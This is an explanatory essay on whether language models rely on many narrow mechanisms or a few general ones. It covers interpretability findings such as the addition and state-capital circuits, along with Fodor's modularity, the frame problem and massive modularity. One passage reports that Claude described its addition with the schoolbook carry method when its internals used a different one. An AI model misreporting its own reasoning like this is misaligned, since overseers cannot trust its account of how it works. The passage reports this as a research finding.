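# Does the generality of language models come from many narrow mechanisms or a few general ones?

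## The question, and the parts of a language model it concerns

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, handle thousands of kinds of task with a single set of learned numbers, called weights. The same model can add 36 and 59, name the capital of Texas, and infer why a character in a story is angry. Nobody programmed these skills one by one; the model learned them by training on huge amounts of text. Each skill may have its own mechanism, which would make the model a collection of thousands of narrow mechanisms, or a few general mechanisms may handle numbers, cities and feelings alike. A developer who wants to remove one dangerous skill needs to know whether that skill has a mechanism of its own.

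*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the addition and capital-city cases in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. For 36 + 59, the model uses two parallel paths. One estimates the total at about 92, the other determines that the last digit is 5, and together they give 95. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model represents Texas before it gets to Austin. The anger case comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025), which had ten open models name the emotion in short accounts of emotional events and traced much of the processing to the middle layers. The people who rated those events tended to report anger when something was unpleasant and someone else had caused it.

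One of these three seemingly separate mechanisms has a part with a surprisingly wide range of uses. The part of the addition path that handles a 6 and a 9 is as narrow as one entry in an addition table, yet it was also active on tables of astronomical measurements and on journal citations, often where a number ending in 5 was expected because 6 + 9 = 15.

### Tokens, heads, neurons and the stream between them

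A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters. It takes in a sequence of them, produces one more, and repeats the process on the longer text. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. At each token's position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream. The list starts out as the token's embedding (a learned list of numbers for that token) and every layer adds to it:

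h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the list after layer l, a(l) is what the layer's attention heads add, and m(l) is what its MLP block adds. Apart from some rescaling, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything earlier components have added. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream as a shared communication channel.

Attention heads move information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how a head reads the streams at the current position and all earlier ones, scores how much each one matters, gathers information from those that matter, and writes the result into the current stream. In "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the stream at "is" holds nothing about Dallas until some head brings that information there.

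The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block works on each position separately. It consists of many neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a simple nonlinear function, and adds a fixed set of numbers back to the stream, scaled by the result. A head or a whole MLP block counts as one component.

This layout doesn't favour either answer. Training could produce a mechanism that serves every task, since every component has access to the same stream, or a component that contributes only on one rare kind of input.

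### Features, and why neurons are the wrong thing to count

Most neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to say what each one is for. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds to both images of cats and images of cars. Researchers therefore look for features instead. A feature is a direction in activation space (a pattern across many of the model's internal numbers) that stands for something recognisable, such as "this text is in French" or "Texas".

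The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with three features in a two-dimensional space, represented by arrows of length one, 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two arrows is −1/2. If only the first feature is present, at strength t, reading along the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2. A function that sets negative numbers to zero then removes the last two readings and leaves the correct one. Two dimensions are therefore enough for three features if only one is present at a time. If all three are present at equal strength, the arrows cancel to zero, and that state cannot be distinguished from one with no features present.

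A sentence involves only a few of the things a text could be about, so collisions are rare and the tradeoff can be worthwhile. The tradeoff is much better in larger spaces, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

This makes mechanisms hard to count, because shared neurons are fairly weak evidence of shared mechanisms. A neuron that is active for both addition and anger may do one general job that both tasks need, or it may carry two unrelated narrow features. Shi and colleagues point out that the second case can arise even without superposition. If two perpendicular features each have their own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, though the features themselves still don't overlap.

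Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that attention heads, like neurons, are polysemantic, and that some representations may span several layers. They conclude that neurons, heads and layers are not the natural units of a network. Two tasks might look alike when a researcher counts heads but quite different when the researcher counts features.

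Sharkey and colleagues say that the term "feature" still lacks a satisfying formal definition, and they leave open whether superposition is true or merely useful. Some features need more than one direction. Bereska and Gavves cite work showing that models arrange the days of the week in a circle and use it for calendar arithmetic.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a small set of neurons or features, together with their connections, that accounts for some behaviour. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe one of the clearest examples in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small models on Python code while forcing almost all the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The model does this in two steps. In the first layer, one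 neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, while another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues tested the circuit by ablation, which means disabling a part by setting its activation to zero, an average or some other uninformative value. They used the average over the training text. The model still did the task when they disabled everything outside the circuit, but performance collapsed when they disabled only the circuit. The circuit's parts are therefore both sufficient and necessary, at least for this task. In ordinary models of comparable quality, which have no constraint on the weights, the smallest circuits for the same set of tasks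 were about sixteen times larger.

Patching replaces an internal activation with one from another input to see what that activation causes. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt about the state containing Oakland and noted which features stood for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link from Dallas to Austin couldn't produce that, so some later step must take any given state and supply its capital. When the researchers swapped in places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to push harder to change the answer. The step seems to work generally across states and somewhat less well for other places.

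Interventions like these matter because finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) illustrates this with block letters that spell a word and are dropped into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use the word for anything.

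Research on anger illustrates the problem. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and extracted a direction for each from its activations. The "angry" direction became active when a user described a coworker who had taken credit for their work and won a promotion with it, though the message never mentioned anger. This suggests that the model uses an abstract concept of anger, but *World Properties without World Models* (2026) reports that averaged static word vectors, which give each word the same list of numbers in every context, reproduce much of this kind of evidence. It does, however, find that directions from stories do reliably but modestly better than directions from the emotion words alone.

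Sofroniew and colleagues also intervened on the model, which gives stronger evidence. Adding the "hostile" direction while the model evaluated an activity lowered its preference for that activity by 303 points on a chess-style rating scale, and adding "blissful" raised it by 212. So the directions affect behaviour. It is harder to say whether they represent emotions or groups of words associated with emotions.

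None of these methods gives a complete picture. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying results on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those results captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The mechanisms researchers can describe are probably the tidier ones.

### Four answers and what would tell them apart

On the narrow view, a language model is general because it has many mechanisms that each handle a small range of inputs. It would have separate mechanisms for arithmetic, capital cities and anger, for example. Some evolutionary psychologists hold a similar view of the human mind, called massive modularity.

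On the general view, a few mechanisms produce most of a language model's abilities, and each operates on many kinds of content. Much the same machinery would combine "Texas" with "capital" and a stolen promotion with the person who stole it.

In the core-and-specialists view, a general system draws on many specialised ones, much as the philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed for the human mind. In the reuse view, tasks draw on a common set of parts and differ mainly in how they combine them, with no central system.

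These views predict different results when a researcher disables part of a model, compares the circuits for two tasks, or edits a single fact.

| View | Disable one part | Compare two tasks' circuits | Edit one fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | A small group of tasks fails and the rest carry on | Little in common beyond handling input and output | The change stays local, and may not reach other uses of the same fact |
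| General | Many unrelated tasks get worse together | Mostly the same parts | A change to the mechanism disturbs many tasks; a change to the content it works on shows up in every use |
| Core-and-specialists | Loss of a specialist costs one kind of task; loss of the core costs tasks that combine several | Same core, different specialists | The change is local to a specialist, and the core carries it to other uses |
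| Reuse | Every task that needs the part gets worse, whatever its subject | Partial overlap, with the common parts in different arrangements | Side effects appear in tasks that use the same parts, and the subject is a poor guide to which |

The last two rows are easy to confuse, because partial overlap between two circuits fits both. Distinguishing them requires comparing at least three tasks, and preferably ten. If every pair of tasks shares the same few parts, that indicates a core, whereas shared parts that change from pair to pair indicate reuse.

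Another complication is that a model may have more than one route to the same answer. In the Dallas case, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut operating alongside the route through Texas. Disabling one of two routes may change very little, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the disabled part did nothing.

### General learning, general mechanisms, general behaviour

People often confuse three claims when they call a language model general. They may mean that it learned everything by one procedure, that the mechanisms it learned work on many kinds of content, or that it can do many kinds of thing. The four views are about the second claim, and neither of the other two settles which view is right.

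The first part is learning, which follows the same procedure for cookery, law and computer code. The model predicts the next token, and training adjusts its weights to improve the prediction. In *No Such Thing as a General Learner*, Chemla and Nefdt (2024) deny that this makes a model a general learner in any strong sense. Every learner needs biases to go beyond its examples, and developers have spent years keeping the designs that do well on language tests and dropping the rest, a process Chemla and Nefdt compare to natural selection.

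Even if the procedure is general, the model may still consist of modules, meaning parts with their own functions that a researcher could disrupt separately. Chemla and Nefdt show this with a simple construction. They place two networks, each the best at a different task, inside a larger network, and add a mechanism that recognises the kind of input and sends it to the appropriate one. The result looks like a single model doing two tasks, but the tasks share only the switching mechanism. Modern networks are large enough to hold many such parts, so the fact that one model does many tasks is no argument against modules.

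This shows what could happen, but not that training produces it. There is also a reason to expect training to favour shared computation. Sharkey and colleagues describe it as a fundamental hypothesis of deep learning that networks generalise because they share computation between cases. A network with completely separate halves would have to learn twice whatever both tasks require. Both points seem right, but we can't tell from either how much computation a given model shares.

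Behaviour doesn't settle the question either, because, as Millière and Buckner stress, two systems can earn the same score by entirely different means. They give the example of GPT-3, an early model that did about as well as nine-year-old children on stories testing whether a reader can track a character's false belief. It did much worse after small changes to the stories that left the required inference intact.

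Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't reliably show which mechanism it used, either. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude explained its answer to 36 + 59 with the schoolbook method of carrying the one, although the researchers had found that it used a different method.

Intervention experiments can tell us more about whether a given model keeps its tasks separate internally than Chemla and Nefdt thought possible in 2024. Tak and colleagues found the middle-layer units that matter for naming emotions, then tested them on a syntactic task with a similar format. Those units weren't critical for the syntactic task, where the model's final layers mattered most. So the model keeps these two tasks separate to some degree. It would take many more comparisons to find out whether the middle-layer units serve emotion alone or all sorts of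 inferences about people and events.

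## Fodor's division between specialised input systems and general thought

*The Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) argues that human perception and speech understanding depend on specialised systems that are largely cut off from the rest of the mind, but that thinking does not. This is the original version of the core-and-specialists view.

Fodor revived faculty psychology, the idea that the mind contains many fundamentally different mechanisms. A faculty can be horizontal, serving many subjects, like a memory that stores faces, tunes and telephone numbers, or vertical, serving only one. Franz Joseph Gall, the founder of phrenology, believed in vertical faculties, and Fodor thought Gall was right about perception and language.

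### Nine marks of a module

Fodor listed nine marks of a module. Most of the examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009).

| Mark | What it means | Human example |
|---|---|---|
| Domain specificity | The system works on a restricted subject matter | Recognising faces, or parsing sentences |
| Mandatory operation | It runs whenever the right stimulus appears | English speakers can't hear English as mere noise |
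| Limited central access | A person can't report the steps before the output | Listeners grasp what a sentence means without noticing how they analysed the sounds |
| Speed | It takes half a second or less | People who repeat speech as they hear it lag by about a quarter of a second |
| Encapsulation | It can't use information held elsewhere in the mind | Some illusions persist when the viewer knows better |
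| Shallow outputs | The results are cheap to compute and fairly unspecific | Vision may deliver "dog" but not "proton" |
| Fixed neural architecture | It has its own circuitry in the brain | A region called the fusiform gyrus, for faces |
| Characteristic breakdown | Damage can remove this ability and spare others | Some patients can't recognise faces but are otherwise normal |
| Characteristic development | It matures on a set schedule | Single words at 12 months, complex grammar at 24 |

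Fodor counted a system as modular if it had most of the nine features "to some interesting extent". He considered encapsulation the most important, partly because it helps explain several of the others. For example, a system that consults little information can be fast.

### Encapsulation and stubborn illusions

If a friend's finger comes at your eye fast enough, you'll blink, even if you are certain the friend would never poke you. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, used this case to distinguish two features of reflexes: they involve no inference, and they take no account of what the person believes or wants. Choosing a chess move involves inference and depends on the player's beliefs and goals. Fodor argued that perception also requires inference, because the light that reaches the eye doesn't fully determine what is out there, but that it resembles a reflex in ignoring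 much of what the viewer knows.

The evidence for the second half is that illusions persist. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. They still look unequal after you have measured them, and wanting them to look equal doesn't change that.

Fodor argued that perception can use some of a person's knowledge without having access to all of it. Many psychologists had assumed that if perception uses background knowledge, then anything a person knows can affect what they see. Fodor agreed that perception needs some knowledge, because inference needs premises, but illusions suggest that it can't use everything a person knows. He called a system with this limited access a module and compared it to a special-purpose computer with its own database. A module can use only that database and the current input, even when the rest of the mind has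 information that would correct it. He also thought this limit helped survival, since an animal is in danger if its hopes change what it sees.

The evidence is more mixed than the Müller-Lyer case suggests. People who see one flash while hearing two beeps report two flashes, and no single specialised system plausibly handles both sight and sound. If the first sound of a word ending in "-eel" is missing, listeners hear "wheel" when the sentence is about an axle and "peel" when it is about an orange, so the meaning of the sentence seems to affect what they hear.

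McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion, Theory-Neutral Observation, and the Diachronic Penetrability*, discuss older findings that some groups, such as hunter-gatherers in the Kalahari, are nearly immune to the illusion. They take this to show that childhood experience shapes the visual system, but concede that it doesn't show that an adult can see the lines differently by learning a fact about them. Similarly, training can change any part of a language model, so the useful question about encapsulation is what a prompt can change after training.

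### Why Fodor thought belief was different

Fodor compared the way people form beliefs to the way scientists confirm theories. He picked out two features of both.

One feature of general thought, in Fodor's account, is that it is isotropic, meaning that anything a person knows may turn out to be relevant to anything else. A doctor with a puzzling case of pneumonia may need to know that the patient's neighbour keeps parrots. Any list of medical facts drawn up in advance could leave out something that matters.

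Fodor called the other feature Quinean, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. How well a belief is supported depends on the person's whole set of beliefs, because people prefer hypotheses that are simple and that disturb little of what they already accept. Simplicity is a property of the whole set, so people cannot look it up in memory as they would a single fact.

An encapsulated system can't have either feature, so Fodor held that thought is not modular. He later criticised the evolutionary psychologists who said it was.

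A researcher can study a module by itself because its input and database are limited. Thought has no such limits, and Fodor judged that cognitive science had made almost no progress in understanding it. He thought modules might be the only cognitive systems that anyone had a serious hope of understanding, so he saw good arguments that a system isn't modular as grounds for "considerable gloom".

### The frame problem

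Artificial intelligence researchers had run into a version of the same difficulty. Suppose a program has one rule for how painting changes an object's colour and another for how moving changes its position. It paints a block blue and moves it to the garden. The program can deduce that the block is in the garden, but not that it is still blue, because neither rule rules out that moving an object changes its colour. A programmer can add a rule that moving an object doesn't change its colour. But with M actions and N properties, covering every such case takes almost M × N extra rules, or nearly 100,000 for a hundred actions and a thousand properties.

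This is the technical frame problem, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, researchers have more or less solved it, but philosophers took up a wider version. When a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, it has to update the recorded location of the cup and of any spoon in it, but not of the teapot. A robot with as much knowledge as a person can't practically re-examine every belief each time it moves, so it should check only the relevant ones. But relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot, whereas if it is cleaning the cupboard, the newly bare patch of shelf matters. Fodor called this problem "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking".

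Fast search doesn't solve the problem of working out what is relevant. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but someone has to think of searching for the two together. Fodor wasn't satisfied by the reply that a machine could use shortcuts and do no worse than people, who also overlook relevant things. That reply leaves open how to choose the shortcuts, which was the original question.

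### Does attention solve it?

A transformer deals with part of this problem by brute force. For each new token, an attention head computes a query q (a short list of numbers) from the stream at the current position. It also has a key k and a value v for that position and every earlier one. The weight it gives to position j is

w(j) = exp(q·k(j)/√d) / Σ exp(q·k(i)/√d)

where d is the length of the query and the sum runs over all those positions. The head then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight. Every earlier token gets a score, whatever its subject, and every score costs one dot product of the same length. So for text in the context window, which is the text a model can take in at once, checking everything is affordable. Some recent designs do restrict many heads to nearby tokens to save computation, which brings back the question of where to draw the line.

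Hamlet's problem also mostly disappears, because the computation for each token ends after a fixed number of layers. It returns in models that write out their reasoning before answering, because they have to determine when they have written enough.

The teacup example also looks different for a transformer, which has no database of beliefs to revise after each event. Later tokens can't alter the streams at earlier positions, so "the spoon is in the cup" and "the cup is in the cupboard" stay as they were when the cup moves. If a question about the spoon comes up, the model has to combine the relevant sentences then, but it never has to list everything that an event leaves unchanged.

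This still doesn't explain how a head gives high scores to the right tokens. Suppose one relevant token has a score (the number inside the exponential) of 5 and all the others have 0. In a text of 100 tokens, the relevant one receives about 60% of the attention weight. In a text of 10,000 tokens it receives about 1.5%, and it would need a score of about 9.6 to get back to 60%. Access to every token is therefore of little use unless the scores separate relevant tokens from irrelevant ones. The parameters that produce the scores come from training, and they approximate relevance with learned shortcuts.

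They are unusually flexible shortcuts, though. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that programs with rules for relevance face a regress, because a program needs a wider context to recognise which features matter, and a still wider one to recognise that context. In a transformer, each layer computes its scores from streams that earlier layers have already adjusted to the surrounding text, so the same sentence about a cup can score high when the task is making tea and low when the task is cleaning. The regress ends at the first layer, which works from the tokens and their positions alone.

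Fodor would probably reply that the main difficulty was always determining which connections are relevant, rather than the computation needed to check them. Attention can compare "banana" with "mandolin", but that doesn't explain why the pair should get a high score. If the pair scores high because similar pairs mattered in the training text, the model will be good at finding connections like those people have already written down. But Fodor was most interested in the new connections behind scientific discoveries.

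This reply seems partly right, but "similar" can be very abstract. The step from Texas to Austin in the Dallas case, for example, works for other states too. Fodor also had no account of how people find what is relevant, and they may well rely on learned shortcuts too. Language models are plainly not subject to the older complaint that AI succeeded only in narrow domains where programmers knew in advance what could matter.

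*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) posed the frame problem in a prompt to see how current models handle it. This is a limited test, because whoever writes the prompt has already left out most facts about the world, and choosing what to leave out is much of the difficulty.

### Knowledge that the context doesn't call up

Fodor's reply is strongest for knowledge stored in the weights. In an ordinary transformer, every MLP neuron runs at every position, so in one sense the model uses all its stored knowledge for each token, but a neuron contributes much only if the residual stream matches what it responds to. The word "Dallas" is enough to bring up Texas, but a fact about mandolins that would solve a problem about bananas has no effect unless something in the text or in the output of earlier layers points towards it. Until then, attention can't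 retrieve the fact, because it isn't at any position.

Written reasoning helps here because once the model has written "mandolin", every later token can draw on it, though something still has to lead the model to write the word. Many large models also have a learned switch that sends each token to only a few of their MLP blocks, so most of their stored knowledge plays no part in processing that token.

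Transformers fit the Quinean feature even less well. Each attention score compares two positions, while the simplicity of a whole story depends on all its sentences together. Several layers together might compute such a property for the text in the context, but no component has access to all the facts stored in the weights at once, so none can weigh them against one another. Training comes closer, since it adjusts all the weights to reduce a single measure of error, but it ends before the model is used. So a transformer in use is close to isotropic over its context, less so over its stored knowledge, and Quinean only in a weak sense.

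The frame problem seems to arise for neural networks even if Fodor was wrong about how people think. He believed that people think in an inner language and couldn't learn to reason in English without already having one, and he understood the frame problem as concerning sentence-like beliefs in that language. *Language and Thought* (2025) argues that language models prove such learning is possible, since they learned to reason in natural language without already having an inner one. Some philosophers would say that the frame problem therefore belongs to a picture of the mind that language models have undermined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites philosophers who argue that the problem arises for neural networks, and the trouble with uncued knowledge suggests that they are right, because a network can fail to use relevant knowledge even if it doesn't store that knowledge as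 sentences.

### Which marks make sense in a network

Fodor's idea of encapsulation applies to language models, although their architecture provides very little of it. A component can't use later tokens or the output of later layers, but it has access to everything else in the residual stream. Millière and Buckner compare the stream to an addressable memory, in which each attention head reads from and writes to a small subspace that may not overlap with those of other heads. A head can therefore leave almost all the available information unused. Fodor wanted the limits on a module's access to information to be fairly rigid and permanent, and learned limits meet that condition once training ends, because the weights no longer change.

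A test for encapsulation in a language model could copy the logic of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines still look unequal after a ruler shows that they are equal. The prompt would state that 6 + 9 makes 14 in this text, and then ask for 36 + 59. Suppose the part of the model that handles a 6 and a 9 still contributes a final 5, even though the model represents the new rule elsewhere. That part would be encapsulated from the rule, as vision is from the measurement. If it contributed a final 4 instead, it would not be encapsulated.

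Limited central access also has a counterpart in Claude. Claude said it had carried the one when it had added by another method, much as people can't report how they parse a sentence. The parallel is loose, because Claude may have repeated the most common explanation in its training text. Anthropic's July 2026 report on representations that Claude can put into words offers a more direct way to study limited central access.

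Researchers can test a language model for characteristic breakdown by ablation, disabling any part and then restoring it, while neurologists mostly have to wait for strokes and injuries. Millière and Buckner warn that polysemantic neurons make the results hard to interpret, since disabling one slightly disturbs many things. Networks also tend to get worse gradually as they lose parts, so a small decline on every task is weak evidence of a general mechanism.

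Domain specificity is testable, but the term is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the range of questions a system can answer from the range of inputs that activate it. The part of Claude 3.5 Haiku that handles a 6 and a 9 is very narrow by the first standard but fairly general by the second, since astronomical tables and journal citations also activate it. Anyone who reports that a component is "domain-specific" needs to specify which standard they used.

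Fodor's criteria of speed and mandatory operation do little to distinguish specialised systems from general ones in a language model. Almost any part of an ordinary transformer would meet both, because every component runs on every token and each layer takes about the same time.

Fixed location has little meaning in a language model. Swapping two neurons in the same MLP block, along with their connections, leaves the model's output unchanged, so a neuron's position within its layer doesn't matter. Depth still matters because earlier layers feed later ones. One can also still ask whether a function has its own dedicated parts, wherever they are.

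Innateness doesn't help identify modules in a language model either. A model's weights start out random, and only its general design, which is the same for every subject, is built in before training. Fodor expected innateness and specialisation to go together. He thought it would be "astonishing" if experience produced specific neural architecture on a large scale, and he complained that theories in which the mind assembles itself from simple elements didn't explain how learning could build anything so elaborate. Training has since built specialised parts from random weights, so finding a module in a language model is not evidence that anyone designed it. The quotation-mark circuit is a small example of a specialised part built this way, though Gao and colleagues had set up their training to encourage tidy circuits.

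## The evolutionary psychologists' case for a mind made of modules

Fodor limited modules to perception and language, and he thought that reasoning must work in some other way. From the late 1980s, a group of evolutionary psychologists disagreed. They argued that people also use specialised mechanisms to choose mates, help relatives and catch cheats, because our ancestors faced each of these as a separate problem. Their thesis, massive modularity, is the closest counterpart in the study of the human mind to the view that language models rely on many narrow mechanisms. The arguments for it that rest on difficulties any learner faces apply to language models much better than those that rest on facts about evolution.

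### Why specialists might beat generalists

Cosmides and Tooby (1994), in *Origins of domain specificity*, argue that natural selection should have filled the mind with specialised mechanisms, much as it gave the body a heart for pumping blood and a liver for removing poisons. Our ancestors had to find food, avoid predators, choose mates and deal with many other recurring problems. These problems often need different solutions. For example, the standards for choosing a meal are a poor guide to choosing a mate. A mechanism that handles both problems has to compromise, so two specialised mechanisms would work better, and natural selection keeps the design that works best.

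Their animal example is the vervet monkey, which has a different alarm call for each of its three main predators. Monkeys that hear the call should climb a tree for a leopard, look up or dive into the bushes for an eagle, and stand up and search the grass for a snake. If there were only one call, they wouldn't know which to do. But this shows only that vervets need three responses, not that they need three mechanisms, because one system for recognising predators could produce all three.

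The point about compromise does apply to gradient descent, the procedure that trains a model by repeatedly adjusting its weights to reduce its error. Suppose two tasks share a weight w, and their errors are (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². The best compromise is w = 0, which leaves each task with an error of 1. If each task has its own weight, both errors can fall to zero. Training can therefore reduce error by separating tasks that need different weights.

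If both tasks have error (w − 1)², however, one shared weight is perfect for both and a second would be wasted. A model has a limited number of weights and a huge range of text to predict, so a weight saved on one task can go to another. We should therefore expect separate mechanisms for tasks that conflict and shared ones for tasks that need the same thing. Cosmides and Tooby think tasks will usually conflict, and see no more reason for two mental mechanisms to be alike than for an eye and a spleen to be. Frequent conflict seems less plausible among the tasks a language model learns, since nearly all of them need grammar and word meanings.

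### What a general learner couldn't find out

Cosmides and Tooby also make the stronger claim that a mind with only general mechanisms could not have evolved. They give three reasons.

The first is that trial and error needs a definition of error, and no single definition works for everything that matters to survival and reproduction. Having sex with a close relative is a mistake, but so is failing to help one. A learner who generalised from the first mistake to "avoid relatives" would fail to help them.

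This reason does not hold for language models, because their training uses one measure of error for every subject. If a model gives the correct next token a probability p, its error on that token is −log p, so a probability of one half gives the same error in a recipe as in a statute. Later stages of training use other measures, such as human ratings, but developers supply those from outside.

The second reason is that nobody lives long enough to observe some of the facts that matter. Cosmides and Tooby illustrate it with the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule for helping relatives. Natural selection favours helping when

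C < rB

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the relative and r is their degree of relatedness, which is ½ for full siblings. If helping costs a woman 1 unit, she should help her brother only when he gains more than 2. Nothing she sees tells her this, and her family won't teach it to her either. Selection favours a brother who presses her to help whenever he gains more than ½, and a mother who does so whenever he gains more than 1. Natural selection can still find the rule, because it compares the results of different designs over thousands of generations.

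A language model doesn't have this problem, because it only has to learn regularities that show up in text. That text includes what many generations of people have found out. A model can learn Hamilton's rule, for example, because biologists have written it down.

Carruthers, in *Moderately massive modularity*, adds a related argument from child development. Young children understand a surprising amount about objects and other people's minds from very little evidence, which suggests that they inherit some of that knowledge. Language models start with random weights instead of inherited knowledge, and they are trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so neither part of this argument applies to them.

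The third reason is combinatorial explosion. Cosmides and Tooby define a truly general system as one with no built-in knowledge of any subject, so it has to consider every option it can describe. Ten successive choices among ten actions give ten billion plans. But a trained language model isn't general in this sense, because its weights hold a great deal of knowledge about what usually follows what, and it calculates its next token without going through possible plans one by one. The argument shows that a capable mind needs a lot of knowledge, but not that each subject needs its own mechanism.

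Comparing training to a human lifetime is also a problem, because gradient descent is closer to natural selection than to a hunter-gatherer learning by experience. Natural selection is a general process with one measure of success, the spread of a design through later generations, and Cosmides and Tooby credit it with building all the specialized mechanisms. So even if their three reasons are sound for humans, they are compatible with a general training procedure building either narrow or general mechanisms.

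### Separable parts and affordable computation

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher, gave massive modularity its most thorough defence in his 2006 book *The Architecture of the Mind*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his main arguments premise by premise. His argument from design runs as follows:

1. Evolution builds biological systems in small steps.
2. A complex system built this way needs parts that can change separately.
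3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the mind probably consists of such parts throughout.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If changing one part of an animal upset all the others, hardly any mutation would be an improvement. Woodward and Cowie (2004) object that evolution often proceeds without separable parts. The number of lungs, for instance, depends on the same developmental processes that make the body symmetrical, so it can't easily change alone. Brain development also seems to prevent one region from growing independently of the others.

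Whatever its merits for animals, the premise doesn't hold for gradient descent. At each step, training changes every weight w by

Δw = −η × ∂L/∂w

where L is the error, η is a small step size, and ∂L/∂w is how fast the error changes with that weight, given the current values of all the others. A mutation is random, so it is safer if its effects stay local. A training step is a coordinated change to the whole network, chosen because it reduces the error. Training therefore has no need to keep its parts separable, though separable parts may still arise for other reasons. Gao and colleagues, for instance, got their tidy quotation-mark circuit by forcing most of the weights to zero.

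A second argument is that if animal minds are massively modular and human minds are small extensions of them, then human minds are probably massively modular too. Critics reply that many small extensions can add up to a different kind of mind. The argument from animals has no counterpart for a network that starts from random weights.

Carruthers's third argument starts from the premise that the mind works by computation, and that its computations must finish in a reasonable time with limited resources. He holds that this is possible only if each system in the mind lacks access to some of the information in the rest of it. He concludes that the mind consists of such systems, and so is probably modular.

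Richard Samuels, another philosopher, found a gap in this argument. A system has to avoid searching all the information it has access to, but its access needn't be restricted, just as someone with a telephone directory can look up one number without reading the rest. The argument's last step is also weak, because a system with restricted access needn't be a module. Transformers illustrate both problems. An attention head has access to every earlier position in the context window, and this takes a manageable amount of computation. And no component has access to all the facts stored in the weights, so every component has restricted access in Carruthers's sense, whether it is used for one subject or a thousand.

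### What counts as a module

Carruthers accepted that massive modularity would be hopeless if modules needed all of Fodor's nine features. He defined a module as a system that has a particular function, can be disabled separately by damage, and has inner workings the rest of the mind can't inspect. He replaced Fodor's encapsulation, which bars a system from using any outside information while it works, with the weaker requirement that it can't use all of that information. A system that can use some of it isn't encapsulated by Fodor's standard.

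Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, go further and treat functional specialisation as the central idea. They complain that much of the criticism of massive modularity targets Fodor's list, which evolutionary psychologists never meant to defend.

Under this looser definition, a part of a language model that copied any repeated phrase, whatever the text was about, would count as a module for Barrett and Kurzban because its function is very specialised. Yet a model made of such parts would fit the general view. Massive modularity makes the same prediction as the narrow view only if its modules are also domain-specific. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one recent reply to critics holds that most defenders of massive modularity do include domain specificity.

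It can also be hard to tell what a part's function is. Cosmides and Tooby imagine someone studying how an unfamiliar appliance works as a paperweight and a hand-warmer, when its design makes sense only once you know that it toasts bread. The closest thing to a designed function for a part of a language model is whatever it contributed to prediction during training. One part of Claude 3.5 Haiku handles a 6 and a 9 in both sums and journal citations, and a researcher who tested it only on sums would misunderstand its function in the same way.

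Carruthers calls his own position "moderately massive" modularity. He thinks there are modules for reasoning as well as perception, including one for understanding other minds and probably one for social contracts. Unlike the most extreme modularists, he allows a non-modular arena for conscious thought and decisions. But he thinks modules create this arena too, because the language module combines the results of the others into sentences, and those sentences make up conscious thinking. He also warns against expecting modules to be elegantly designed, because evolution makes new mechanisms by linking and adapting old ones. As one example, he cites an account in which the system for understanding other minds is a messy assembly that includes some general-purpose parts.

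### Catching cheats with four cards

The best-known evidence for a reasoning module comes from a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in 1966. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they need to turn over to check the rule. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break it. Most people choose D but leave out 7, and many choose 3 instead.

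People do much better when the rule is that anyone who drinks alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show beer, soda, 25 and 16. They see they need to check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. The logical form is the same, so the subject matter must be making the difference. Psychologists call this a content effect.

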